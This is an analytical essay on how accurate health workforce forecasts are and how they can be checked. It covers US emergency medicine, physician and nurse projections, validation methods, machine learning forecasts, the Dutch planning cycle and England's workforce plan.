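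Emergency medicine residents had feared an empty job market ever since the study came out, according to Gettel, Courtney and Venkatesh's *Emergency Medicine Workforce Entry & Attrition* (2022). Unfilled residency places in the specialty rose from 14 in the March 2021 match to 219 a year later. In 2023 there were 554, then a record for the specialty, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Match Day ’24* (2024).

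The drop in filled places came in the first match after the surplus forecast. The pandemic, which put emergency departments under great strain, could also explain the drop, but students who applied in the autumn of 2020, during its first year, filled all but 14 places. The timing therefore favours the forecast as a cause but doesn't prove it, because the strain may have built up slowly.

The recovery points the other way. Emergency medicine filled 95.5% of its places in 2024 and, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Match Day 2025* (2025), 97.9% in 2025. Credentialing Resource Center's *Key takeaways from Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that a record 3,058 applicants matched in March 2026, but the share of places filled fell to 95.6% because programmes had added so many. Students came back although HRSA still projects a large surplus for 2039. They may have mainly been avoiding pandemic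 conditions, or they may have stopped believing the forecast, which researchers had begun to criticise in 2022. ACEP itself has changed its position, and its *Match Day 2026* (2026) welcomes the growth because "all signs point to increasing demand".

Whatever caused the dip, it has little effect on the 2030 workforce. Marco and colleagues published the number of residents they expected to graduate each year. Most emergency residencies last three years, so each match can be compared with the number of graduates they forecast for three years later. The numbers matched before 2026 are calculated from the unfilled places and the fill rates.

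| Match | Applicants matched | Graduates assumed three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 2,700 | 2,805 |
| 2023 | about 2,500 | 2,861 |
| 2024 | about 2,900 | 2,918 |
| 2025 | about 3,000 | 2,976 |
| 2026 | 3,058 | 3,036 |

Over the five years, the specialty recruited about 400 to 500 fewer people than the forecast assumed, which is 5% or 6% of the projected surplus. The actual difference is probably smaller, because unmatched applicants can fill empty places after the main match. Even if programmes had stopped growing after 2023, the projected surplus would have fallen only from 7,845 to 6,785.

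Raising the assumed attrition rate from 3% to 4% removes 5,359 physicians from the surplus, more than ten times as many as the poor matches did. Gettel, Courtney and colleagues, in *The 2013 to 2019 Emergency Medicine Workforce*, found a rate well above 3% even without counting physicians who left only temporarily.

These measurements cover 2013 to 2019, before both the pandemic and the forecast, so neither can have caused the difference. The assumption was already too low when the forecasters made it. If there is no surplus in 2030, somebody will probably say that the warning prevented it. That explanation is unlikely given the match figures, unless the warning also drove practising physicians out of the specialty.

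### American physicians as a whole

The evidence that forecasts changed their own outcomes is weaker for the national surplus forecasts, although these are often described as larger examples of the same effect. In 1980 the Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee, whose expert panels estimated the need for each specialty, forecast a surplus of 145,000 physicians by 2000. It expected a supply of nearly 643,000, which implies a requirement of about 498,000.

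By the mid-1990s, the country's supply of doctors was well on its way to exceeding the committee's forecast, according to a report from the National Academies Press. If the warning had defeated itself, supply would have fallen short. Health Capital Consultants' *Provider Supply Series* nevertheless says that medical schools adjusted their enrolment in response to the committee, causing a significant shift in supply. Both accounts can be true. According to the National Academies Press, the number of American medical graduates stayed constant while hospitals took on more residents from abroad. A warning that restrains one source of doctors has little effect on the total if employers can turn to another.

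In 1994, Jonathan Weiner, working for the federal advisory council on medical training, made a second surplus forecast, predicting 165,000 excess specialists by 2000. *Adjusted Needs Modeling the Specialty Physician Workforce*, an article by workforce researcher Richard Cooper in AANS Neurosurgeon, describes how the forecast led to calls to close 20 medical schools, sharply reduce specialty training and cut funding for foreign graduates.

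Cooper told an audience that the surplus by 2000 was nowhere near the predicted 165,000 doctors, according to California Healthline's *PHYSICIAN SURPLUS*. The warning, made six years earlier, could not have prevented a surplus of that size, because training a specialist from the start of medical school takes longer than that. Students could respond quickly only by choosing a different residency, and some did. Weiss, in *Primary care?*, describes a rush into general practice in the early 1990s, when students heard that managed care would need many more generalists, and a retreat when that need did not appear.

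The forecast more likely missed because of a wrong input. Weiner based the number of physicians required on health maintenance organisations, which used few physicians, and expected much of American medicine to eventually resemble them. Cooper objects that these organisations covered a small and shrinking part of clinical practice. He had a reason to be harsh because he was promoting a rival model based on economic trends, but the spread of tightly managed care did stall.

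It's also possible that some of the surplus was real. The 1980 committee forecast the need for physicians, as judged by its panels, and additional doctors usually find work. If they were all busy, employment statistics would not show that a country had 145,000 more physicians than the panels thought necessary.

One effect of the surplus forecasts came too late to affect any score of their accuracy. In 1997, while many experts still expected too many doctors, Congress capped the number of residency places that Medicare would pay for. The cap had almost no effect on the supply of doctors in 2000, the year the forecasts were for, but it restricted training for decades afterwards.

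Opinion had reversed by 2002, when Cooper and colleagues published a forecast of a physician shortage. The AAMC promoted an expansion of medical schools by about a third, from 16,488 places in 2002 to 22,239 in 2020. New students at osteopathic colleges, which also train fully licensed physicians, rose from 4,950 in 2008 to 8,442 in 2018. Nobody can say how much worse the shortage would be without these graduates, because HRSA's forecasts since then start from the enlarged workforce. Marco and colleagues cite the medical school expansion as a reason more students were considering emergency medicine, so the response to a forecast of national shortage helped produce the later forecast of a surplus in that specialty.

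### American nurses

Nursing is where a shortage forecast is most likely to prevent the shortage it predicts, because nurses train much faster than doctors. In 2000 Peter Buerhaus, Douglas Staiger and David Auerbach forecast that the American nursing workforce would be about the same size in 2020 as it was then, and nearly 20% smaller than required. They expected the large older generation of nurses to retire without enough successors, because few young women had chosen nursing in the 1980s and 1990s.

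The number of full-time-equivalent nurses aged 23 to 26 then rose by 62% between 2002 and 2009. Auerbach and colleagues' later figures imply a nursing workforce of about 3.2 million in 2018 and 2019, compared with roughly 2 million around 2000.

The warnings probably contributed. In 2002 Johnson & Johnson launched a national campaign to recruit nurses, and Congress passed a law to fund nursing education. But hospitals were already short of nurses and raising pay, which would have attracted students even without forecasts for 2020. The recessions of 2001 and 2007–9 also made a secure job more attractive.

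The size of the increase suggests that the forecast also contained an ordinary error. A workforce of 2 million that is 20% below requirements implies a requirement of about 2.5 million. If students and governments had responded just enough to close the gap, employment would have stopped near that figure. Employers went on to hire about 700,000 more, so the estimate of requirements was too low, as Abt's had been for anaesthesiologists. The supply model may have been sound apart from its assumption about new entrants, which is the part a response to the warning would affect.

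### Two remedies and their limits

An analyst can rerun the old forecast with the real training intake, as the Dutch researchers did in their backtest. This removes any effect the forecast had on how many people started training, and the analyst doesn't need to know why they changed their minds. The method works well for emergency medicine, where the real and assumed intakes are close, and it would be the natural way to score the nurse forecast of 2000.

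Rerunning the forecast with the actual number of first-year trainees does not remove the forecast's other effects on the workforce. Anaesthesiology practices postponed hiring and residents abandoned their training, and neither change shows up in that number. Entering the actual dropout and retirement rates as well would leave nothing to test.

Forecasters can instead publish a *conditional forecast*, which predicts the gap for different intakes, such as 1,000 or 1,500 people starting training each year. Boeken and colleagues prove that this solves the prophet's dilemma under a strict condition, that the forecast has no further connection with the outcome once the intake is fixed. In the earlier example, the ministry could read that the surplus will be 1,000 if it does nothing and 100 if it cuts, and both statements would stay true whichever it chose.

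The requirement fails if the forecast also changes hiring or retirement. Making such forecasts from past data is difficult as well, because one event may affect both intake and demand. Managed care, for example, discouraged students from entering anaesthesiology and was also expected to reduce demand for anaesthesiologists. A forecaster who used those years to estimate the effects of a small intake would partly be measuring the effects of managed care, and would mislead a minister who cut places for some other reason.

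Scoring is harder still because only one intake happens. If the country trains 1,000 people a year, the forecast for 1,500 remains untested, although the minister needed both forecasts to choose. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules, such as the interval score, no longer guarantee honest forecasts in this situation. A forecaster might find the outcome after a cut much easier to predict than the outcome without one. The forecaster can then exaggerate the surplus that would follow from keeping the places, persuade the minister to cut, and get a good score on the easier forecast, while nobody can check the exaggerated one.

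Boeken and colleagues show that, in some settings, adding the decision-maker's benefit to the forecaster's score restores the incentive to forecast honestly. For a health ministry, that benefit would depend on how close the country came to having the right number of doctors, which nobody can measure.

A forecaster can also keep a forecast secret. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which cannot influence anybody. A research group could seal a forecast today and open it in 2041, and none of its error would come from people reacting to it. But the group would still have to predict how students respond to other published forecasts, and a minister choosing next year's intake could not use the sealed one.

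## What can be tested before the target year arrives?

Nobody can score a 15-year forecast before its target year, but modellers can check many of its parts, such as exit rates and working hours, within a year or two. These checks are much better at exposing a bad forecast early than at showing that a forecast is good.

### Five kinds of validation

Health economists, who also model the distant future, have a standard list of checks. It was drawn up by a task force of the International Society for Pharmacoeconomics and Outcomes Research (ISPOR) and the Society for Medical Decision Making. *Model Transparency and Validation* (Eddy, Hollingworth and Caro, 2012) describes five kinds of validation. The last two columns of the table apply them to a 15-year workforce forecast.

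| Kind | What the modeller does | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Asks experts to judge the structure, data, assumptions and results | A missing influence or an implausible result | Whether the experts are right about the future |
| Verification | Checks the computer code | Programming errors | Whether the correct calculation is also the right one |
| Cross validity | Compares the results with other models | Results that depend on the choice of model | Errors that all the models share |
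| External validity | Compares the results with real-world data | Failure to reproduce the present or past | Whether past relationships will last |
| Predictive validity | Compares the forecast with later events | The real forecasting error | Everything that has not happened yet |

Eddy and colleagues consider external and predictive validity the strongest types. The Dutch backtest of GP supply is an external check, and Roberfroid's scoring of old French forecasts is a predictive one. A ministry that must set training places this year can test a new forecast's face, internal, cross and external validity, but not its predictive validity.

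Predictive checks are rare even in health economics. *Predictive validation and the re-analysis of cost-effectiveness* (2017) reports that none of 81 published papers on cardiovascular cost-effectiveness models included one. According to *Evaluating the Validation Process* (2024), the field still lacks standard procedures for validation and has not settled who should oversee it.

### How HRSA validates its model

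HRSA follows the ISPOR list. A panel of workforce experts reviewed the model's framework. Staff check the code, compare each parameter with its source, enter extreme values to see whether the results respond as expected, and compare each year's equations with the previous year's. These steps would catch a misplaced decimal point but not a wrong assumption about how doctors will work in 2039.

HRSA combines external and predictive validation into one step and gives two examples, both of external validation. In one, its modellers compare disease prevalence in the simulated population with published figures. They also use this comparison to calibrate the population, so a good match afterwards is partly a result of the calibration.

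In a better test, HRSA applies national patterns of hospital use to each state's population and compares the resulting inpatient days with those the American Hospital Association reports. The two figures differ across states. HRSA can't tell how much of the difference comes from influences missing from the model and how much from patients who cross state borders for care.

Both comparisons concern the present, so a model could reproduce today's illnesses and hospital days in every state and still be badly wrong about 2039, because the forecast depends on how health care use, staffing and retirement change. HRSA's documentation describes no comparison of an earlier HRSA projection with later data, although some target years have passed. In 2008, starting from 2000 data, the agency projected a shortage of about 49,000 physicians by 2020, according to *Health Care Workforce* (2013), a report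 by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. HRSA could at least compare the physician supply it projected for 2020 with the actual supply.

The agency has tested one equation on data it held back. In 2019 it asked whether dental insurance would predict visits to dentists and hygienists better than medical insurance does. Its analysts fitted the equations to a random 75% of the survey records and predicted the other 25%, repeating this ten times. The total errors of the two versions never differed by more than 0.5%. This shows that the choice of insurance measure hardly matters for predicting the visits of other people in the same survey years, but the test did not measure how well either version predicts visits fifteen years later.

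### What published studies check

Academic modellers do little more. *Methods for health workforce projection model* (Lee, Crettenden and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 40 studies, published between 2010 and 2023, that projected both supply and demand. The median projection covered 15 years.

| Check | Studies out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Varied the inputs (sensitivity analysis) | 13 |
| Compared the model with historical data | 8 |
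| Asked experts to confirm the model's structure | 4 |

Lee and colleagues call the expert panels "external validation" and the comparison with past data "internal validation". In ISPOR's terms, an expert panel tests only face validity. Readers therefore need to check which meaning applies when they read that a workforce model has passed external validation.

Tests against past data can also be easy to pass. Lee and colleagues report a rule of thumb that an error below 10% is reasonable. In a workforce growing by 2% a year, a forecast of no change would have an average error of about 6% over five years, so it would pass.

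The review covers only journal articles in English, so it leaves out checks that agencies describe in their own reports. Lee and colleagues also propose a 30-item reporting guideline, under which modellers should list and justify their assumptions, name every data source, and explain how they handled uncertainty and validated the model. This would help outsiders rerun a forecast later, which Keyfitz found impossible with the population projections of his time. But modellers have to report validation results only "if applicable", and no item covers how the same team's earlier forecasts turned out.

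### Yearly checks of entry, exit and hours

The most useful early test is to compare each input with new data every year. Suppose a country has 10,000 doctors, the modeller assumes that 3% leave each year, and 4% do. After one year the workforce is only 1% smaller than forecast, which looks like a success. But 400 doctors have left instead of 300. If doctors decide independently, chance typically moves the number of leavers by about 17:

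√(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17

A difference of 100 is far too large to be due to chance, so the exit rate fails its test in the first year, fourteen years before the error in total supply reaches 11%.

The assumed leaving rate takes longer to test in a small specialty. If a modeller expects six of 200 doctors to leave each year and eight do, the difference is smaller than the 2.4 by which chance typically moves the number. It would take about six years of such differences to be reasonably sure that the rate is wrong. In practice it may take longer, because a recession or a new pension rule affects many doctors at once.

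A yearly check could have caught an outdated assumption in Belgium's workforce plan. According to Roberfroid and colleagues, planners had assumed since 1997 that 100 of the 700 new doctors planned each year would come from abroad. Belgium issued 138 visas to foreign doctors in 2005 and 430 in 2007, after the European Union had expanded. The 2007 excess of 330 was almost half the planned yearly total, yet the planners had not updated their projections by 2009. A check would not have shown how many doctors to add to the projections, because nobody knew how many of the newcomers would stay after specialist training.

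Some models make it simple to check their inputs against new data each year. The Dutch nurse model in *Identifying strategies to reduce the shortage of Dutch registered nurses* counts the nurses entering and the nurses leaving between the last Friday before Christmas in one year and the same Friday in the next. Users can change the working hours, absence, entry and exit inputs. A Czech projection to 2035, described in *Sustaining the nursing workforce in ageing health systems*, takes its entry and exit rates from the averages of 2019, 2020 and 2022. Those averages, which include the first year of the pandemic, can be checked against each later year of data.

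A yearly check can't show whether a change is temporary or lasting, as the fall in American nurse numbers in 2021 showed. It also tests only the assumption for the current year. If a modeller expects doctors to retire later from 2035 onwards, data from 2027 can't test that directly.

Demand is harder to check in this way, because the use of care depends on how many doctors are available.

### How much do successive editions change?

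When an agency publishes a new forecast every year or two, an analyst can follow its figures for one target year. If F₁ is the figure in the first edition, Fₙ the figure in the latest and A the eventual outcome, then

F₁ − A = (F₁ − F₂) + (F₂ − F₃) + … + (Fₙ − A)

Analysts can measure how much a forecast changes between editions before the target year arrives. The first edition's error is the sum of these revisions and the error that remains in the latest edition. If two editions' forecasts for 2040 differ by 1,000 doctors, at least one must be wrong by 500 or more.

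The direction of revisions can also be tested, because a forecaster who uses all the available information should revise upwards about as often as downwards. Six revisions in the same direction would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so they suggest that the forecaster is adjusting too slowly or repeating a mistake. With yearly editions, that evidence takes six years to collect.

Forecasters revise their projections because of new data, new methods or new definitions. Only new data directly test the old forecast's assumptions. HRSA's shortage figures have changed for all three reasons, so the changes alone don't show how well its earlier assumptions held up. To test those assumptions, the agency would have to rerun its old model on the new data.

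Revision analysis also requires regularly published forecasts. GAO found that HRSA had awarded five contracts for new projections after 2008 but had published none of the projections by September 2013. Congress was still relying on a forecast that used data more than ten years old. HRSA now updates its model every year, but nobody appears to have published an analysis of the revisions.

Small revisions between editions of a forecast are weak evidence that it is accurate. A forecaster who never changes an assumption will make no revisions, and editions that all leave out the same future event will agree until it happens.

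### Sensitivity analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller varies an input and measures how much the result changes. This table uses the same country of 10,000 doctors, where 400 join the workforce and 3% leave it each year.

| Input raised by 10% | Change in supply in year 15 |
|---|---|
| Entrants (440 instead of 400) | +4.4% |
| Exit rate (3.3% instead of 3%) | −3.4% |
| Working hours | +10% |

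Working hours matter most here because they affect every doctor at once. But some inputs are more likely than others to be off by 10%. For American emergency physicians, even the lowest observed exit rate, 3.8%, was more than a quarter above the assumed 3%. Modellers therefore need to know how wrong each input has been in the past, but few have kept a record.

Some modellers draw all the inputs at random from probability distributions and repeat the calculation many times to get a range of results. Roberfroid and colleagues cite a study of hospital beds and doctors in China where this produced more useful ranges than changing one input at a time. The range still depends on the chosen distributions, which is why simulation did not prevent the Australian forecast from overestimating retirement.

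Sensitivity analysis can't show that a forecast is accurate. It shows which inputs deserve a yearly check.

### When models agree

Disagreement between models shows that they can't all be right. Spetz compared two forecasts of the number of American nurses in 2035. They differ by 1.17 million, so at least one will be off by 585,000 or more.

Agreement between forecasts is harder to interpret. *Geographic variation in supply, demand, and adequacy of the obstetrics and gynecology* projects the number of American obstetricians and gynaecologists using HRSA's own model, so a match with HRSA's results would be a check of the arithmetic. In Austria, *Future gaps in the public provision of health services in Austria* checks its demand forecast for specialists in internal medicine against a simpler one based on the number of people per specialist. The comparison can show whether the more detailed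 method changes the forecast. But both methods carry present staffing forward, so they could agree and both be wrong if that staffing is inadequate.

HRSA has few models to compare with its own. It notes that states and associations usually estimate demand by extending today's ratio of staff to population. The formula for combining countries also applies to models, so five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 would count as only about 1.2 independent models.

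Ontario's ophthalmologists show that the spread between models can be wider than the uncertainty any one of them reports. Roberfroid and colleagues list four estimates of how many the province would require in 2005:

| Method | Full-time equivalents required |
|---|---|
| Ratio recommended by experts | 489 |
| Substitution model | 526 ± 16 |
| Use of care | 559 ± 17 |
| Need | 585 ± 16 |

The highest and lowest of the last three differ by 59, more than three times the margin of error of either, although Roberfroid and colleagues describe the three as quite close. The margins reflect uncertainty within each method, but not uncertainty about which method to use.

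### Can anyone score the experts?

When data are missing, modellers ask experts. Lee and colleagues found that many parameters came from expert opinion or earlier studies. A common way to collect expert opinion is a *Delphi panel*, in which experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. The answers usually move closer together, but they may be converging on a mistake.

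Experts also judge the results. Waddell and Wilson (2019), in *Exploring Models for Health Workforce Planning*, interviewed 11 people who knew the planning systems in Canada and four other countries. Some said that planners can overcome poor data by asking health professionals whether the estimates match clinical reality. This test is weak when the same professionals supplied the assumptions behind the estimates.

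Nobody seems to have scored the experts behind a workforce forecast, but planners could do so by asking each expert for 80% ranges on quantities that will be measured within three years, such as exit rates or hours. Suppose one expert expects an exit rate between 2.5% and 3.5%, another expects 3% to 6%, and the actual rate is 4.8%. For an 80% range, the interval score is the width of the range plus 10 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. The first expert scores 1 + 10 × 1.3 = 14, and the second scores 3.

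If twelve experts gave a range for each of ten questions, the planners would have 120 ranges but only ten outcomes to check them against. By contrast, getting ten outcomes from 15-year forecasts that don't overlap would take 150 years.

Planners can also test a long-range judgement early. The Dutch experts' estimates raised projected demand for GPs in 2019 from 7,807 FTE to 9,056, an increase of 16% over ten years, or about 1.5% a year on top of population change. If they were right and change was steady, the GP work required per person of a given age should have risen by about 4.5% by 2012. The check is imperfect because GPs who are already busy can't deliver the extra work, but a fall would have been a warning.

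Forecasters who do well on short-range questions may not do well on long-range ones. Tetlock's specialists forecast better than generalists on questions about nuclear weapons but not on questions about borders. Similarly, an expert who knows when colleagues will retire may know no more than anyone else about how technology will change their work.

### Do more complex methods forecast better?

No published comparison appears to show that microsimulation or machine learning forecasts a health workforce more accurately than a simple model 15 years ahead. One of Waddell and Wilson's interviewees thought that added detail could make forecasts worse. Every extra factor, such as the effect of technology on productivity, needs its own forecast, often from very little data.

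HRSA's experiments suggest that added detail often changes little. In 2019 the agency replaced its equations for doctor visits with a type better suited to data in which many people have no visits, and the projections hardly changed. When its researchers let nurses' pay influence whether and how much they worked, most effects were as expected, but many were tiny or statistically insignificant. Neither experiment tested whether the projections became more accurate. Microsimulation has other advantages, such as producing forecasts for small areas and estimating the effects of a change in insurance coverage.

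Machine learning has a better record over short horizons, where data are plentiful. *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine* (Park and Newbold, 2026) cites a review which concluded that machine learning can forecast demand for nurses more accurately than traditional methods where the data allow. Most of this work concerns how many nurses a hospital unit needs. For example, *Machine Learning Versus Traditional Statistical Models for Emergency Department Volume Forecasting* (Huang, Okonkwo and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods for forecasting emergency visits seven days ahead. Eight years of daily data contain over 400 separate seven-day windows for testing such forecasts. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce*, a systematic review, found that the evidence for AI in workforce planning was limited and came largely from modelling, prototypes and opinion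 surveys.

Researchers who forecast further ahead have far less data. *Predictive modelling of vascular surgery trends using machine learning* forecasts surgery at two Irish centres up to 2050 from 22 years of records grouped into four periods. It gives no prediction intervals because they would imply more precision than four data points can support.

A larger study of doctors in Kazakhstan seems to favour machine learning for forecasts one year ahead. *Forecasting the Regional Demand for Medical Workers in Kazakhstan* (Koichubekov, Omarkulov and colleagues, 2025) used data on 16 regions from 2000 to 2024. At that range, a neural network had an average error of 3.19%, against 3.69% for ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extends a series from its own past. But the paper then used the network to forecast nine years ahead, to 2033.

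They also did not report a no-change benchmark. The capital had 10,540 doctors in 2024 and had gained about 350 a year since 2000. If growth was roughly steady, a forecast of no change would have missed by about 4% each year. The neural network missed by 5.41% for the capital and ARIMA by 9.94%.

In *Forecasting the Dialysis Burden in Japan*, Şahin, Aylı and Paksoy (2026) fitted seven methods to the number of dialysis patients from 1983 to 2017 and tested them on 2018 to 2022. They then refitted the methods to all the data and projected patient numbers to 2050. Because the test covered only five years and the projection extends 28 years beyond the data, the test can reveal little about how accurate the later projections are.

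| Method | Average error, 2018–2022 | Patients in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 1.03% | 397,393 |
| Regression on trend, population and age | 2.47% | 499,625 |
| ARIMA with population and age | 3.61% | 295,506 |
| Polynomial curve | 3.77% | below zero from 2044 |
| ARIMA | 3.88% | 393,178 |

The polynomial did slightly better in the test than ARIMA but then forecast a negative number of patients. The two machine learning methods did worst, with errors of about 10%. Both use decision trees, which group similar past years and reuse their outcomes, so they can hardly project a rising number beyond its past range. But one of them came third of the seven methods for new patients per year, a series that was no longer rising.

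Şahin and colleagues prefer a weighted average of all seven methods, which had an error of 0.60%. They set the weights from each method's error in 2018 to 2022, so those years can't fairly test the average. The average projects 322,454 patients in 2050, a fall of 7%, but the polynomial, whose projection is impossible, has 11.2% of the weight. Without the polynomial, and assuming the two tree methods stay near the present level, the same weights give about 398,000 patients, a rise of 15%.

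An older forecast did better. In 2012 Nakai and colleagues projected that the number of Japanese dialysis patients would peak around 2021 at about 350,000, then decline as the population shrank and aged. The number reached 349,700 in 2021 and fell the next year. This is a single success, and deaths from COVID-19 may have contributed to the decline, but the forecast was published nine years ahead, which is a harder test than any of the newer methods has yet been put to.

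## How can training places be planned when the forecast cannot be checked in time?

Planners need long-range forecasts even though short ones are more accurate. In a backtest, Van Greuningen and colleagues found errors four times as large at 15 years as at 5. But they explain that a short forecast leaves little time to close a gap, so the yearly intake would have to swing widely, and training institutions cannot expand and contract that fast.

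Suppose a country needs 300 more GPs, GP training takes three years, and the government can change class sizes starting with the class that begins in a year. If the target year is five years away, only two classes can finish in time, and each needs 150 additional trainees. If it is fifteen years away, twelve classes can finish in time, and each needs 25. With a normal intake of 500, that is a 30% increase per class in the first case and 5% in the second. Planning further ahead allows the smaller increase but relies on a less accurate forecast.

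Van Greuningen and colleagues recommend keeping the long horizon, monitoring the workforce continuously and repeating the forecast often. Dutch planners have worked roughly this way since 2000.

### The Dutch planning cycle

The Dutch government capped medical school places in 1972, later built its own models to keep the number of doctors per head constant, and in 1992 left planning to the professions. When signs of a shortage appeared in the late 1990s, national planning returned under the Advisory Committee on Medical Manpower Planning, which still runs the forecasts. The committee's founders wanted to avoid what economists call the *pork cycle*, in which a shortage prompts a training boom, the new workers arrive years later and cause a surplus, and cuts to training then cause the next shortage.

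The committee repeats the same steps about every three years for all medical professions:

1. Researchers rerun the model from the latest data, as they did for GPs in 2009, and calculate the yearly intake that each demand scenario would require.
2. Representatives of the professions, insurers and training institutes discuss the draft and agree on their advice.
3. The health ministry discusses the advice, and the government sets a training budget, which largely determines the number of places.

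A new intake takes one or two years to agree and put into effect. The next round then starts from newer data, so planners can correct an error before it has built up for fifteen years. The advice can still change a lot between rounds. Van Greuningen and colleagues show that the advice from one scenario was lowest in 2000 and 2006 and highest in 2009. The government also doesn't have to follow the advice. In 2000 the GP intake was below the advised number, which the committee had used partly to signal a coming shortage. In 2006 and 2009 the ministry, the training institutes and the committee largely agreed.

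After ten years, Van Greuningen and colleagues used four indicators to judge whether the planning had kept GP supply and demand in balance.

| Indicator | 2000 | 2009 or 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet demand, as estimated by the committee | 5% | about 0% |
| Vacancies per 100 GPs | not given | 1.7 |
| GPs still looking for the kind of practice they want | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| Inhabitants per FTE GP | 2,483 | 2,350 |

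They conclude that the planning appears to have succeeded. The evidence is consistent with that but thin. The committee that gives the advice also estimated the unmet demand. The last row shows that the country had about 6% more GP time per inhabitant, but not whether 6% was the right amount. There is no comparison with a country that did not plan. Waddell and Wilson say the Dutch model stabilised a volatile labour market, but their source is the same evaluation.

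### What a ministry can do with an uncertain forecast

The simplest policy is to base the number of training places on the single best estimate. This is easy to budget for, but it does not account for the possibility that a shortage does more harm than a surplus of the same size.

Many planners add scenarios. Most of the systems Waddell and Wilson looked at start with a base case, in which conditions stay much as they are, and then change one thing at a time. Alberta reruns its simulation with an input raised and lowered to get a range for the number of doctors required. In New Zealand, clinicians described possible future services to complement the usual models, but participants complained that the energy this generated was often lost before it changed policy. Scenarios often have this weakness because a minister still has to fund a single number of places.

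A *robust choice* is an option that does tolerably well in every scenario, even if it isn't the best in any of them. To find one, the planner doesn't need to know how likely each scenario is, only which outcomes would be intolerable.

With *flexible capacity*, the planner tries to make mistakes easier to correct by shortening training, letting more kinds of staff do a task, or recruiting people who have already qualified. England has mainly corrected past planning errors by hiring more or fewer qualified staff, primarily from abroad, according to *NHS England's modelling for the Long Term Workforce Plan* (2024) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Between 2014–15 and 2022–23, yearly new UK registrations of nurses trained outside Europe rose from 665 to 24,355, while those of UK-trained nurses rose by only a third. Nursing schools could not have expanded that quickly.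 But a planner doesn't control the supply of nurses from abroad. New registrations of nurses trained elsewhere in Europe fell from 9,389 to 805 in the two years after 2015–16, a period that included the vote to leave the European Union.

### A worked decision

In an invented country with 10,000 GPs, an intake of 500 trainees a year keeps the number steady. Twelve classes can finish training within fifteen years, so 100 extra trainees a year would add 1,200 GPs by then if none of them leave. Intakes of 500, 600 and 700 would therefore lead to 10,000, 11,200 and 12,400 GPs, and the planner has to choose between them.

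Demand in year 15 could be any of those three numbers. The planner thinks the low and middle paths each have a 40% chance and the high path 20%. Each GP the country lacks costs it $300,000 a year in care that patients go without, and each surplus GP costs $100,000 in wasted training and pay. The table shows the cost in year 15, in millions of dollars.

| Intake | Low demand | Middle demand | High demand | Average | Worst case |
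|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 360 | 720 | 288 | 720 |
| 600 | 120 | 0 | 360 | 120 | 360 |
| 700 | 240 | 120 | 0 | 144 | 240 |

An intake of 600 has the lowest average cost, but a planner who wants to minimise the largest possible *regret* would choose 700. Regret is the cost of a choice minus the cost of the best choice for the demand that actually occurs. Each demand path here has an intake that fits it exactly and so has a cost of zero, which means the regret equals the cost in the table. The largest possible regret is 720 for an intake of 500, 360 for 600 and 240 for 700.

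The two rules disagree because of the probability the planner gave to high demand. Moving from 600 to 700 saves 360 if demand is high and costs 120 otherwise. If p is the probability of high demand, the larger intake is cheaper on average when

360 × p > 120 × (1 − p), or p > 25%

A planner who puts the chance at 20% should choose 600 training places, and one who puts it at 30% should choose 700. No record of 15-year forecasts is long enough to show which planner is right.

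The least-regret rule avoids that question but depends heavily on the costs. If a missing GP cost less than twice as much as a surplus one, 600 would become the least-regret choice. The rule also gives unlikely scenarios as much influence as likely ones, so anyone who can add an extreme scenario may be able to change the answer.

Suppose the planner reviews the intake after five years and knows by then which path demand is following. Five of the twelve classes have started and seven can still change, but the training institutions can raise or lower the intake by at most 100 trainees. If the country started with 600 and demand is high, the planner raises the intake to 700. The twelve classes then supply 1,900 of the 2,400 additional GPs required, and the shortage of 500 costs 150, compared with 360 without the review.

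| First intake | Low demand | Middle demand | High demand | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 150 | 510 | 162 | 510 |
| 600 | 50 | 0 | 150 | 50 | 150 |
| 700 | 170 | 50 | 0 | 88 | 170 |

An intake of 600 is now the best choice by both rules, and its average cost has fallen by more than half. The planner's guess about probabilities also matters less. If the low and middle paths remain equally likely, starting with 700 would be cheaper on average only if the probability of high demand were above about 36%.

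The example optimistically assumes that the planner can recognise the path within five years. If demand grows steadily, the country will need 10,000, 10,385 or 10,743 GPs in year five, depending on the path. Each figure is less than 4% above the one before, and the planner can't observe demand directly.

The review also works only because GP training is short. If training took ten years from medical school to practice, every class that started after the review would finish after year 15, too late to change the number of GPs in the target year. This is a good reason to adjust the intake into specialised training, as the Dutch do, and keep medical school intake fairly steady.

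### England: two plans in two years

NHS England's *NHS Long Term Workforce Plan* (2023), the basis for doubling medical school places, projects supply and demand for 52 professions up to 2036–37. It sets demand in the launch year equal to the permanent and temporary staff at work in March 2022, which gives a starting shortage of about 150,000 full-time equivalent staff. It then projects the use of each service. Annual visits to accident and emergency departments, for example, rise from 23 million to 41 million, although the population is projected to grow by only 4.2%. A 55% rise in the number of people over 85 explains some of the difference.

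The National Audit Office had full access to the model and could reproduce the central calculation but not the published figures. Late in the process, analysts had adjusted training places and foreign recruitment by hand in spreadsheets until supply met demand, and they had not recorded every change. The plan also gave only one path for demand, so its estimated shortfall of 260,000 to 360,000 staff leaves out uncertainty about demand, which is probably the largest uncertainty.

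Productivity matters nearly as much as demand. The modellers assumed gains of 1.5% a year up to 2024–25, none for the next two years, and 0.8% a year from 2027–28. In the plan itself, NHS England aims for 1.5% to 2% a year, which is higher because it also counts changes that the modellers had included elsewhere in the calculation. Better buildings and technology, such as speech recognition, remote monitoring and AI, were to provide 0.5 to 1 percentage point of this. The rest was to come from new roles, cheaper settings for care and similar changes. In internal documents, NHS England called the aim "highly ambitious" and made it conditional on forty new hospital schemes by 2030 and a doubling of digital spending. The government was by then planning only 32 of the hospital schemes.

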